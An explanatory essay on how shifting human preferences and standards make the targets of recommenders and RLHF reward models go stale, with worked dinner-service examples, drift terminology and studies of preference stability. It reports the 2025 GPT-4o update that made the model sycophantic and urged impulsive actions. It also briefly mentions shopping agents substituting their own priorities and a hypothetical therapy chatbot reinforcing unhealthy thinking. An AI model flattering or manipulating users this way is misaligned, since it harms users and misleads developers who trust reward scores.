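# How changing human preferences move the target of models that predict or influence people

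## What does it mean for a model's target to move?

Many machine-learning models have people as their subject matter. A shopping site runs a model that predicts what a visitor will buy, and a chatbot is a language model that its makers have adjusted until people approve of its answers. Each such model has a target: whatever its makers want it to predict or bring about, such as the purchase a person will make or the answer a person will approve of. Developers take the target from records of what people chose or liked at some earlier time. People then change, and the right output for the same input changes with them. Objective drift is this change over time in the right target for a model already in use, when people's preferences, behaviour or standards move and the model stays as it was. (The phrase has another use, not meant here, for AI agents that stray from the goal a user gave them; *CAVEAT*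 (2026) applies it to shopping agents that put a priority of their own in place of the user's.)

A dinner service shows a customer a few dishes every evening, using a model that has learned from last year's orders which dish she is likely to pick. She ordered lamb curry most Fridays, so it is at the top of her list on Fridays. In January she gives up meat. On the next Friday, her address, the menu and the model are the same, but the top suggestion is now wrong.

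### Where a target comes from

*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wolt, a delivery company that operates in more than 30 countries, trains the model that ranks restaurants and shops in its app. The training data are past sessions in the app. In each session, the store the customer bought from is labeled 1 and every other store on offer is labeled 0. These labels are the answers that training treats as correct, and the model learns to rank the store labeled 1 as high as it can. Clicks are used only as an auxiliary signal. The engineers discard sessions that ended without a purchase, so a customer who left because she liked nothing on the list contributes no labels.

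In *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*, Granado, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tried both clicks and purchases as training signals at iFood, the largest food-delivery platform in Latin America. They found that purchases worked better, because clicks often reflected mere browsing. In 0.5% of cases, their system shows a customer two randomly drawn collections of dishes or restaurants, and the model learns to predict which one the customer bought from. Social media companies usually have no purchases to train on, so they rely on signals that are easier to collect. X, for instance, ranks posts in its For You feed by a weighted combination of predicted probabilities that the user will engage with them.

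The target is harder to write down for a language model, since nobody can list the right answers to every request. Developers usually handle this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments, most often by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a second model, called the reward model, to those judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the people who made the comparisons, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

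The step from comparisons to scores rests on a short formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. For each recorded comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers the scores of rejected ones.

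The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore establish which of two answers people prefer, and how reliably, but not whether either answer is good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown. A rating does provide information about quality, because a person who gives a single answer two points out of five, or a thumbs-down, has judged it against something other than a competing answer.

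### What people do, what they prefer and what they will accept

Suppose the dinner customer stops ordering lamb curry. The orders alone do not settle what has happened.

Perhaps the only restaurant that made the curry has closed, or money is short, or her sister is staying for a month and hates it. Her behaviour has changed, but her preference, meaning her own ranking of the dishes, may be the same. With the old menu, the old budget and no sister, she would order the curry again. If she has given up meat, her ranking has changed, though her behaviour may lag behind it because people keep ordering out of habit, or because they are tired and a dish is at the top of the list. Her standard, meaning the level an option must reach before she accepts it, can also change while her ranking stays the same. After eating at some very good restaurants since last year, she may still rank curry above soup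 and soup above pizza, but no longer think the curry is worth the money, and so close the app. Wolt's rule for selecting sessions would exclude that last evening from the training data.

Drift requires that the correct answer for the same input change, so some variation in what a person wants is not drift. Granado and colleagues observe that the same customer may tolerate an hour's wait for food at 11:00 and be extremely impatient at 11:50 on a working day. A model that has the time as an input can represent this difference, and the correct answer for 11:50 on a Tuesday has not changed. Applying this condition needs some care when the mix of inputs changes too.

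People's behaviour can differ from their stated preferences. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Users' stated interests matched their clicks better than chance, but covered only some of the categories they clicked on most. Many clicks came through parts of the app other than the recommendation list, such as headline modules and search. The logs recorded that somebody had opened an article, but not how long they stayed. Park concludes that stated preferences, recommendations and clicks are "informative but not interchangeable". The app also kept only the latest version of each profile, so researchers cannot use the logs to distinguish a user who never clicked in line with her stated interests from one whose interests had changed since she stated them.

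Economists call the preferences inferred from people's choices revealed preferences. *Compass* (2026), a paper on adjusting social media feeds, notes that these can differ from the preferences the same users express when asked. One possible reason, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), is that clicks and views, especially when people make many of them quickly, over-represent fast and reactive responses. If that is right, a feed could closely track a change in its users' impulses but miss a change in what they would choose on reflection.

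The standard deserves separate treatment because it can move alone. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor reads answers from two anonymous language models and then votes for one of them, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. In their account the visitor perceives some quality in each answer and holds a threshold. She marks both as bad when even the better answer falls below the threshold:

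max(quality of A, quality of B) < threshold.

Unless both answers fall below her threshold, a visitor prefers the better one, and the threshold doesn't affect which she picks. Chen and colleagues restricted their analysis to models whose versions were fixed. In fourteen pairs of such models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all the fixed pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People ranked the answers as before but accepted fewer of them. Chen and colleagues concede that the votes can't show whether people raised their thresholds or got better at noticing faults, but either way, people now judge the same answer more harshly. A reward model trained only on which answer won would have captured almost none of this change.

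### Predicting people and acting on them

Whether anyone notices that a target has moved depends on what the model is for. If a restaurant kitchen uses the dinner model only to forecast how many curries to prepare, it can compare the forecast with the actual orders and notice a stale target when curry is left over. Wolt's engineers retrain their ranker every day, and saw no clear trend in its performance over roughly the first 28 days after training. That suggests a month-old target still works well enough on average, although one customer who has stopped eating meat would barely affect an average over a whole country.

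Lenders have faced this problem for decades. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) used the records of 92,258 customers who took out 24-month personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997. A rule built on data from just before that period sorted customers into good and bad risks, and the unchanged rule performed worse over the years. Hand called this population drift, a term that covers changes in who applies and in how the same sort of applicant repays. Credit-scoring firms, Hand reports, updated such rules every few months for this reason, but errors took a long time to show because a bank cannot be sure that a borrower is good until the loan has run its full term. By the time the bank had complete outcomes for its first 5,000 customers, it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th.

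A system that acts on people can hide the problem altogether. Suppose the dinner service has a reward model, fitted to last year's choices, that gives lamb curry a score of 2 and lentil stew a score of 0. By the formula above, the customer should choose the curry 88% of the time. After January the true figure is, say, 12%. A forecaster would discover this within a few weeks of orders. But a service trained to make the highest-scoring suggestion offers curry every evening and collects its two points every evening, exactly as it did last year. The score cannot fall, because the old reward model computes it and nothing the customer now does enters the calculation. A developer who watched only the average score would see a system in good order. (The service might also alter her tastes by putting curry in front of her every night, which is a further complication.)

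Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that common practice builds in this weakness, because existing techniques for making AI systems act on human preferences represent those preferences by a single reward function that does not change. In their thought experiment, developers learn a reward model of one user, Charlie, at the outset and then use it to train a therapy chatbot over long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers measured his preferences, the chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them himself. The example assumes that nobody updates the reward model.

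Fresh feedback does not always fix the problem either. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, and such data can favour agreeable answers. The company's standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, then began to withdraw it three days later. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users' preferences had changed that week. The ratings were a poor measure of what served users from the start. But an outdated measure can also give good scores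 while the service gets worse, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which problem has occurred.

### A record with a date on it

The standard loss for a reward model uses a prompt, the answer a person chose and the answer that person rejected, but not the date of the choice. A comparison from three years ago therefore counts as much as one from last week, which does no harm when the right answer never changes, as in arithmetic. Lambert traces this practice to the origins of reinforcement learning, in problems where the same action in the same situation always earns the same return. He writes that human preferences "constantly drift", and he suspects that they may shift even while an annotator works through a long run of examples.

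An old order shows that on a certain evening, given a certain menu and certain prices, this customer took the curry. Treating it as a specification of what the service should offer her this year assumes that she still wants what she wanted then. That assumption is often true, and no model could learn from the past without something like it. But her preferences can change without any sign of it in the record. Wolt's model partly allows for this by taking as an input the time since each earlier purchase, so that it can learn to give an order from fourteen months ago less weight than one from last week.

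Judgments of acceptability also go out of date. Chen and colleagues write that such labels "carry a time stamp", because a comparable voter in 2024 would have been more likely to reject an answer of the same quality that voters accepted in 2023. A developer who pools the two years mixes two standards under one label. Institutions also revise their standards, and more abruptly. Hand notes that lenders commonly count a borrower as in default after three months of arrears, and that four months might serve them better if economic conditions changed. When a bank adopts the new definition, some of its old labels become wrong, and it can correct them only if it has kept the payment records.

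People sometimes intend a request to govern their later ones. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Her first request is evidence of what she wanted at the time, but it is also an instruction about how to treat her later requests. More recent data could show that Alice's wants have changed, but not whether the assistant should now do as she asks.

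## How does a change in what people want differ from a change in the inputs?

A dinner service that has learned from last year's orders can make mistakes because it now receives different requests, or because people who make the same requests now want different food. In the first case, the old orders are still good evidence of what people want. In the second, they reflect preferences that have since changed, so more orders from last year would not help.

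### Splitting the joint distribution

Let X stand for what the model receives, such as the day of the week, and Y for the right output, such as whether the customer wants meat. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination, for instance a weekday request from someone who wants meat. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how often each output is right for a given input. An input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept drift, in the sense used here, is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Objective drift that comes from people's preferences is one kind of concept drift, but concept drift can also happen when preferences stay the same. For example, if a factory improves a product so that fewer units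 are defective, P(Y|X) changes for a model that predicts defects.

The same joint distribution also splits into P(Y) P(X|Y), which gives a third term, label shift, for when P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) connects label shift with problems such as medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. In a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. But a cough is now more likely to mean flu, so P(Y|X) has changed too. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) defines label shift as leaving P(Y|X) unchanged. Souza and colleagues point out that this is true when each input can belong to only one class, but not when classes overlap. The classes overlap a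 great deal when a model predicts what people want for dinner.

Authors do not agree on what "concept drift" covers. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, complained that the field used its terms inconsistently. They define a concept as the whole joint distribution, so any change in it is concept drift, and they call a change in P(Y|X) "class drift". Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, also apply the term to any change in the joint distribution, because a growing number of publications do. They call a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) alone "actual" drift. A method that "handles concept drift" may therefore have passed tests in which only the inputs changed, and such tests do not measure how well it copes when what people want changes.

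### The dinner service in numbers

Suppose 80% of requests are for weekdays and 20% for weekends, and people want meat on 60% of weekdays and 90% of weekends. The service always suggests meat, which is right for 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% of requests. No rule based on the day does better, because people want meat more often than not on both weekdays and weekends.

If weekday requests fell to 40% of the total, perhaps because the service had become popular for weekend parties, but people still wanted the same things on each kind of day, the rule would still be the best one. Its accuracy would rise to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%.

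With the original mix of requests, if the share of weekday requests where people want meat falls from 60% to 30%, accuracy drops to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%. A new rule, "suggest meat only at weekends", would be right on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74% of requests.

| | At first | Fewer weekday requests | Less wish for meat on weekdays | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for weekdays | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
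| People want meat on weekdays | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| People want meat at weekends | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of "always suggest meat" | 66% | 78% | 42% | 66% |
| Best rule | always meat | always meat | meat at weekends only | meat at weekends only |
| Accuracy of the best rule | 66% | 78% | 74% | 82% |

In the last column, where both changes happen together, the old rule scores 66%, the same as at the start, but this is now 16 points below the best available rule. A manager who followed only overall accuracy would conclude that nothing had happened. Researchers have disagreed about how often both changes occur together. Souza and colleagues report an earlier view that this is rarer than a change in just one factor, but see no reason to believe it. Lu and colleagues write that the two often occur together in real applications. That seems more likely for a service with human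 customers, because events that change people's tastes, such as a new job, a new baby or a recession, will often change when they order too.

In this example, the wish for meat changed on weekdays but not at weekends. Webb and colleagues call a change that applies to only some of the inputs "subconcept drift". Their example is a new type of fraud that doesn't change the signs of older types. The service's old weekend orders are still accurate, so a developer who deleted every record from before the change would lose them needlessly.

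### Reweighting old records

When only the inputs have shifted, a developer can make old data stand in for new data by counting some records more than once and others less than once. The weight of a record with input x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Suppose the service holds 1,000 old orders. Of the 800 for weekdays, 480 were for meat, and of the 200 for weekends, 180 were. After weekday requests fall to 40%, each weekday record gets the weight 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each weekend record gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The weighted count of meat orders is 480 × 0.5 + 180 × 3 = 780 out of 1,000, which is the 78% found above. The developer gets the correct new accuracy without any new labels. The only new information needed is the share of weekday requests, which the service can count as they come in.

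In this case reweighting corrected the estimate of accuracy but didn't change the rule, because it was still the best one. Reweighting can also change the rule when a model has to compromise between inputs. Suppose the share of people who want meat has settled at 30% on weekdays and 90% at weekends, and the service prints one suggestion on a flyer for the whole week. If 80% of requests are for weekdays, a meatless suggestion is right 58% of the time and meat 42%. If 40% are for weekdays, meat is right 66% of the time. The better suggestion has changed although nobody's wishes have, and a developer would learn this from old orders weighted to match the new mix of days. The same can happen, to some degree, with any model too simple to treat each input separately.

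Even here, the method can't account for inputs that are missing from the old records. If the service never used to open on public holidays and now does, P_old is zero for those days, so there are no old records to weight.

Reweighting does not correct for the second kind of change. The shares of weekday and weekend requests are still 80% and 20%, so every weight equals 1, and the old data still give 66% when the truth is 42%. Choosing other weights for the two kinds of day does not help either. A weight that depends only on the day multiplies the 480 meat orders and the 320 meatless ones alike, so meat's share of weekday orders stays at 60%. To reach 30%, the developer would have to count each weekday meat order as half an order and each meatless one as 1.75. The developer could choose those two numbers only by already knowing that the figure is now 30%, which is what the service was trying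 to learn. The service needs new evidence of what people want, in the form of orders, ratings or answers to a question collected after the change.

### What the inputs can show on their own

Monitoring the inputs avoids the need for new labels, which are often slow or expensive to get, but it can prompt unnecessary retraining and miss a change in what people want. In the dinner example, an input monitor would raise an alarm when weekday requests fell to 40%, although accuracy had gone up and the rule was still the best. It would not raise one when the weekday wish for meat halved, because weekdays made up 80% of requests both before and after. As Souza and colleagues point out, if P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, the unlabeled data have the same distribution before and after the change. A larger sample or a more sensitive test would not help, since there is no difference in the inputs to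 detect.

False alarms are also a problem. Souza and colleagues describe a model of fish behaviour that takes water temperature as an input. A consistent change in temperature is easy to detect statistically but may be too small to affect the fish.

A service that does collect labels can learn more from them by keeping the accuracy for each kind of input separate. In the column of the table where both changes occur, overall accuracy is 66% as before, but accuracy on weekdays has fallen from 60% to 30%. Reweighting helps here as well, as a check. If only the inputs had shifted, the old orders predict an accuracy of 78%, and the missing 12 points must come from a change in P(Y|X). (With real orders, a gap of this kind could also be noise.)

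Inputs alone carry information about a change in wants in one situation, label shift. In the original data, about 73% of the requests for meat and 94% of the requests for other food fall on weekdays. If those two figures are fixed and the weekday share of all requests rises from 80% to 86%, the share of people who want meat must have fallen from 66% to about 40%. But if the rise was an ordinary input shift, in which people with the same tastes order more often on weekdays, the share who want meat is still about 64%. The service observes the same 86% in both cases, so it can choose between 40% and 64% only by assuming which kind of shift occurred.

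Souza and colleagues report a common guide to that choice, which is to assume input shift when the input determines the label and label shift when the label determines the input. By this guide, the dinner service should assume input shift, since wanting steak does not change what day it is. Webb and colleagues doubt that the guide is much use in general, because in most real tasks some inputs influence the label, some depend on it, and others share a cause with it. For example, a person who wants to eat less meat may well start ordering on different days. Inferring what people want from input counts would be unwise without some labels to check the answer against.

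### When somebody revises the definition

An institution can also change P(Y|X) by redefining the right output. Suppose a bank flags any payment above 5,000 as suspicious and then lowers the threshold to 3,000. The right output changes for payments between the two figures, although the bank's customers still pay for the same things in the same way. Webb and colleagues count such cases as ordinary class drift, and give the example of a new tax law that changes which taxpayers count as compliant.

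In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) argues that this treatment discards information. Most methods for handling drift infer a change from a run of errors or from altered data. But the bank knows the date and exact wording of the revision, so it doesn't have to wait for its model to fail.

The bank's old records are also more useful than those in the dinner example. The bank can relabel a payment of 4,000 from last March by applying the new rule to the stored amount. Nobody can update a curry order from last March this way, because no rule turns a customer's old order into what she would order today.

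Most records don't need rechecking. Lowering the threshold from 5,000 to 3,000 can affect only payments between those amounts. If the old rule flagged every payment that was large or foreign, a foreign payment of 4,000 was already flagged and stays flagged. Lamaakal's method compares the two versions of the rule, looks up which conditions decided each old label, and rechecks only the records whose label might change.

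Lamaakal tested the method on simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and a citation graph of research papers, using purpose-written definitions that were then revised in controlled ways. Across five kinds of revision, an unchanged model averaged 82.7% accuracy under the new definitions. Relabelling every record and retraining from scratch raised this to 92.8%. The selective method reached 92.3% while reprocessing 14.7% of the records, and took 179 seconds, compared with 993 for the full procedure. A standard detector that triggered retraining when it found signs of drift reached 87.6%, and training on only the most recent fifth of the data reached 88.5%. Knowing the revision therefore improved accuracy by four or five points compared with trying to infer it from the data.

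These tests suit the method because a computer could execute every revised rule in that comparison. Even so, the selective method found only 94.6% of the records whose labels had changed. Lamaakal proves that it misses none when the rules are executable and the certificates that a label is unaffected are sound, so the working version evidently did not quite meet the proof's conditions. Lamaakal notes that the method saves less when a revision affects most of the records or when nobody has stored the information on which the old labels depended.

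Many definitions cannot be run as code. If a company rewrites its guidelines for the people who compare chatbot answers, somebody has to judge the answers again, because no program can work out what those people would have chosen under the new guidelines. The rise in standards that Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena is even harder to handle, because no one announced it and the stored votes include no measure of quality that a developer could compare with a new threshold.

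### Hidden context

A serious objection to this distinction is that it takes the list of inputs as given. What looks like a change in P(Y|X) may be a shift in an input the service does not record. Perhaps the customer's tastes haven't changed, but she has a new job or has read something about her cholesterol. If so, whether a change counts as one in preferences or in inputs depends on which inputs the developer happened to record.

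*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes problems in which the right answer depends on a "hidden context" that the learner cannot observe. One example is a system that moved work between computers in a cluster when some of them were overloaded. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on how much disk, processor and memory its work needed, but the system could observe only the lengths of the queues. When the mix of work changed, the right decision for the same queue lengths changed too. Another example is fashionable haircuts, since Beatles fans and Depeche Mode fans had different ideas of what was fashionable. Lesort and colleagues attribute every change in a data distribution to a hidden context variable of this kind, and suggest a user's mood as an example for a recommendation system.

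In symbols, if h is the hidden variable, then

P(Y|X) = Σ_h P(Y|X,h) P(h|X).

P(Y|X) is the sum of P(Y|X,h)P(h|X) over the possible values of h. It can therefore change when P(h|X) changes, even if P(Y|X,h) stays fixed, so that people in the same full circumstances always want the same thing.

The weekday wish for meat can halve in this way. Suppose that people who ate meat for lunch at work want it again at dinner on 20% of weekdays, while everyone else wants it on 70%. At first, 20% of weekday requests come from people who had meat for lunch, so the overall share wanting meat at dinner is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. Then some large employers open canteens, and 80% of requests come from people who had meat for lunch. The overall share falls to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, even though people's tastes, given what they had for lunch, have not changed.

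If the service recorded lunches, it would face no concept drift. The rule "suggest meat, except on weekdays to people who had it for lunch" would be the best one both before and after the canteens opened, and would be about 76% accurate before and 80% after. Reweighting would work too. If each old weekday order from someone who had meat for lunch counted four times and every other old weekday order counted a quarter of a time, the weighted share of meat orders on weekdays would be 30%, the correct figure.

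But the service does not record lunches, so it cannot tell which of its old orders should count four times and cannot apply the weights. Its data look the same as they would if people had simply come to want meat less often: 80% of requests are for weekdays, and the share of those where people want meat has fallen from 60% to 30%. The best rule that uses only the day is the same in both cases. So the objection is right that the distinction depends on the choice of X. But for a deployed model, X is fixed, and P(Y|X) for that X determines how often the model is right.

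### The case for stable tastes

Economists have made the strongest general argument that tastes do not change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They wrote that one does not argue about tastes for the same reason that one does not argue about the Rocky Mountains: both will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

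In Stigler and Becker's model, households have tastes for "commodities" that they produce from purchased goods and their own time, skill and knowledge, rather than for the goods themselves. In their main example, the commodity is music appreciation, which a listener produces from time and a stock of "music capital" built up by earlier listening. As the stock grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so the listener consumes more of it. Stigler and Becker would explain what an observer would call an acquired taste for music as a fall in the time needed to produce appreciation, with her taste unchanged.

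They explain other apparent changes of taste the same way. Heroin, they suggest, is an input to euphoria, and past use makes euphoria more expensive to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to its price, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, even though his tastes stay the same. Advertising changes what people believe, rightly or wrongly, a product will do for them. People who follow fashion want social distinction, and which clothes provide it depends on what others are wearing.

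Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Critics have doubted that it explains as much as it seems to. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, Jacobs (2016) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that saying listening changes music's ability to produce relaxation "does not appear radically different" from saying it changes the taste for music. Jacobs also cites Joel Sobel's complaint that the modeller can freely choose the stock of capital and how it works, so practically no observation could refute the theory. Jacobs adds that "tastes changed" is just as hard to refute when nobody specifies how they changed. A modeller can always keep preferences stable by adding another factor, unobservable if necessary, and to that extent Jacobs considers their stability a matter of definition.

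Philosophers have also asked whether new information accounts for every change in preference. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes one model in which it does, and others in which a person's prior beliefs or basic desires can change too. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) objects that the information-only model leaves out changes that come from experience or from a shift in psychology. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, likewise hold that some preferences change fundamentally, without new information about something the person already wanted. A child who wanted to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer tax accountancy, and it is not obvious that he had the same underlying aim all along and only became better informed about it.

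A dinner service doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Suppose Stigler and Becker are entirely right, and the customer who gave up lamb curry has always wanted good health and pleasant evenings in the same proportions, but has changed her estimate of what curry does for her health. Her ranking of dishes has still changed, and this matters to the service because it suggests dishes. People's rankings of dishes can change by any amount while their underlying tastes for health and pleasure stay stable.

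Redescribing a change in tastes as a change in inputs is useful when it identifies a variable that someone can measure. A developer who is told only that tastes have changed doesn't know what to look for, but one who is told that more people are eating meat at lunch can ask customers about lunch, or use an office delivery address as a rough substitute. The redescription can also be tested. If it is right, 20% of people who had meat for lunch should still want meat at dinner. It also helps when contexts recur. Webb and colleagues count it as recurring drift when a person uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. If the model has the phone's location as an input, the drift becomes a difference between two familiar inputs.

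Adding inputs in this way stops helping when taken to the extreme. If a developer added the date to the inputs, P(Y|X) would never change, because each date would have its own fixed probabilities, and all drift would be input shift by definition. But the old records contain no examples from next Tuesday's date, so they can't be reweighted to match it, and an input monitor would report a change every day. The day of the week is a good input because every Tuesday resembles earlier ones in ways that matter for dinner. The customer who has just given up meat for the first time has no earlier meatless months for a model to learn from. Other customers may have given it up before her, and their orders could show what she is likely to want now, if the service can find out that she has stopped eating meat.

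## How often do preferences change, and how can change be told from noise?

The dinner customer, who nearly always orders lamb curry, orders lentil stew one Friday. She may have given up meat, or she may have just wanted something different that night, but the service records the same order either way. Even people whose preferences haven't changed sometimes answer the same question differently. That variation is noise, and anyone with only two answers to compare can mistake it for change.

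### Asking the same question twice

A researcher can measure noise by repeating a question before the person's preference has had time to change. Suppose a customer picks curry over stew with probability p each time she is asked, independently of her other answers. Two of her answers then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.9, a fairly firm preference, they differ 18% of the time even though her preference hasn't changed.

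Now suppose the researcher returns a month later, when the probability of picking curry is q. An answer from the first visit differs from an answer from the second with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-visit rates leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

Suppose a person chooses one option over another with probability 0.9 on a first visit and 0.6 on a later one. If she answers the same question twice in one visit, her answers differ 18% of the time on the first visit and 48% on the later one, an average of 33%. Answers from different visits differ 42% of the time. The extra 9 percentage points are the square of the change in probability (0.3² = 0.09). If her preference had stayed the same, there would be no excess, however noisy her answers were. One person gives too few answers to estimate these rates, but a researcher can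 average over many people and questions.

Memory can distort the calculation, because someone who remembers her answer from ten minutes ago may repeat it to be consistent. This makes noise look smaller than it is and change look larger. A temporary mood can also look like a change of preference. If she is tired for a whole session, both of her answers in that session reflect it and may differ from her answers in the next. Comparing sessions separated by different lengths of time helps distinguish moods from lasting changes. Passing moods make sessions a week apart disagree about as much as sessions two days apart, whereas lasting changes add up, so disagreement grows with the gap.

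### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used both kinds of repeat in a study of moral choices. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, life years to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had asked 30 people and then another 82 the same kind of question, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

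In the newer study, participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the two patients each time. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

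Keswani and colleagues took each participant's most frequent answer to a repeated case as the usual one and counted departures from it. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their "usual" answer about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten. These figures are below 50% because one side always comes up at least half the time. On the hardest cases, participants were therefore more consistent than coin tosses, but not overwhelmingly so.

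The 6–20% figure mixes noise with change because it pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. Keswani and colleagues collected the answers needed for the subtraction above, but they do not report the two rates separately, so readers cannot do the subtraction from the published figure.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the flips were more than random noise, because they were more common in difficult cases, among people who used more features, and among those who took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it may seem, because fixed preferences would also produce more flips in difficult cases. The researchers measured difficulty by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's other choices and checking how close the two patients' scores were. Under that model, a patient with a two-point lead is chosen 88% of the time, so two answers to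 the same question differ about 21% of the time, compared with half the time when the scores are equal.

Better evidence of change comes from models fitted to each session separately. Keswani and colleagues applied each participant's models to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often two sessions' models agreed, beyond what chance would produce. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 60 choices determine the weights of eight features only roughly. But that imprecision affects sessions two days apart as much as sessions eight days apart, so it doesn't explain why agreement fell as the gap grew. The correlation was small (−0.12) but statistically clear, so some participants do seem to have changed how they chose within about a week.

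### How much of the error comes from change?

The researchers also tested how well models predicted these people. They split participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their fitted models. The group that was steadier on both measures had 147 members, the group that was less steady on both had 153, and the two mixed groups had about 50 each. When a neural network was trained on a participant's own choices, its error rate on held-out choices was 16 percentage points higher in the least steady group than in the steadiest. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on all participants' choices together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less well than the individual networks did.

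Keswani and colleagues tested whether predictions became less accurate over time by training a network on one session and testing it on the later ones. For the least steady group, errors rose with the number of choices since training. The increase was statistically significant when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant when it was trained on the second.

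For networks trained on the first session, the published regression implies that the error rate for the least steady group rises from roughly 27% at the tenth choice after training to 31% at the 240th. For the steadiest group, it rises from about 15% to 17%. The least steady people were therefore 12 points harder to predict almost as soon as training ended, and the gap then widened by only about 2 points. Most of their extra errors must come from something other than change since training, such as noise or a way of choosing that the network could not capture from so few examples. Retraining more often would prevent few of these errors.

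The study lasted days, and its participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions. It therefore provides little evidence about how much the same people's views would change over a year, or how stable transplant doctors' views would be.

### Reflection, fatigue and simplification

Participants who answered consistently relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the one they already valued most. Keswani and colleagues consider several explanations. Mental fatigue may have led people to ignore the less important features. Alternatively, people may begin with a complicated rule and simplify it as making choices helps them work out what they think. Or they may have reflected on the cases and revised their moral views.

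Three hypothetical participants might stop taking obesity into account after the second session for different reasons. Ana has decided, after thinking it over, that it is unfair to hold a patient's weight against him. Ben is tired and reads only a few lines of each description. Carla still thinks obesity matters a little, but has stopped checking it because she noticed that life years gained nearly always decides the choice. All three can make identical choices, and a model fitted to those choices will give obesity no weight for any of them.

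More choices of the same kind will not show why each person stopped counting obesity, but choices under different conditions might. Ben would probably start counting it again after a good night's sleep. Carla would start again if both patients stood to gain the same number of years. Ana would not start again in either case. A researcher could also ask them for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues argue that learning from preferences needs such information, because even repeated choices don't make clear why any one person changed.

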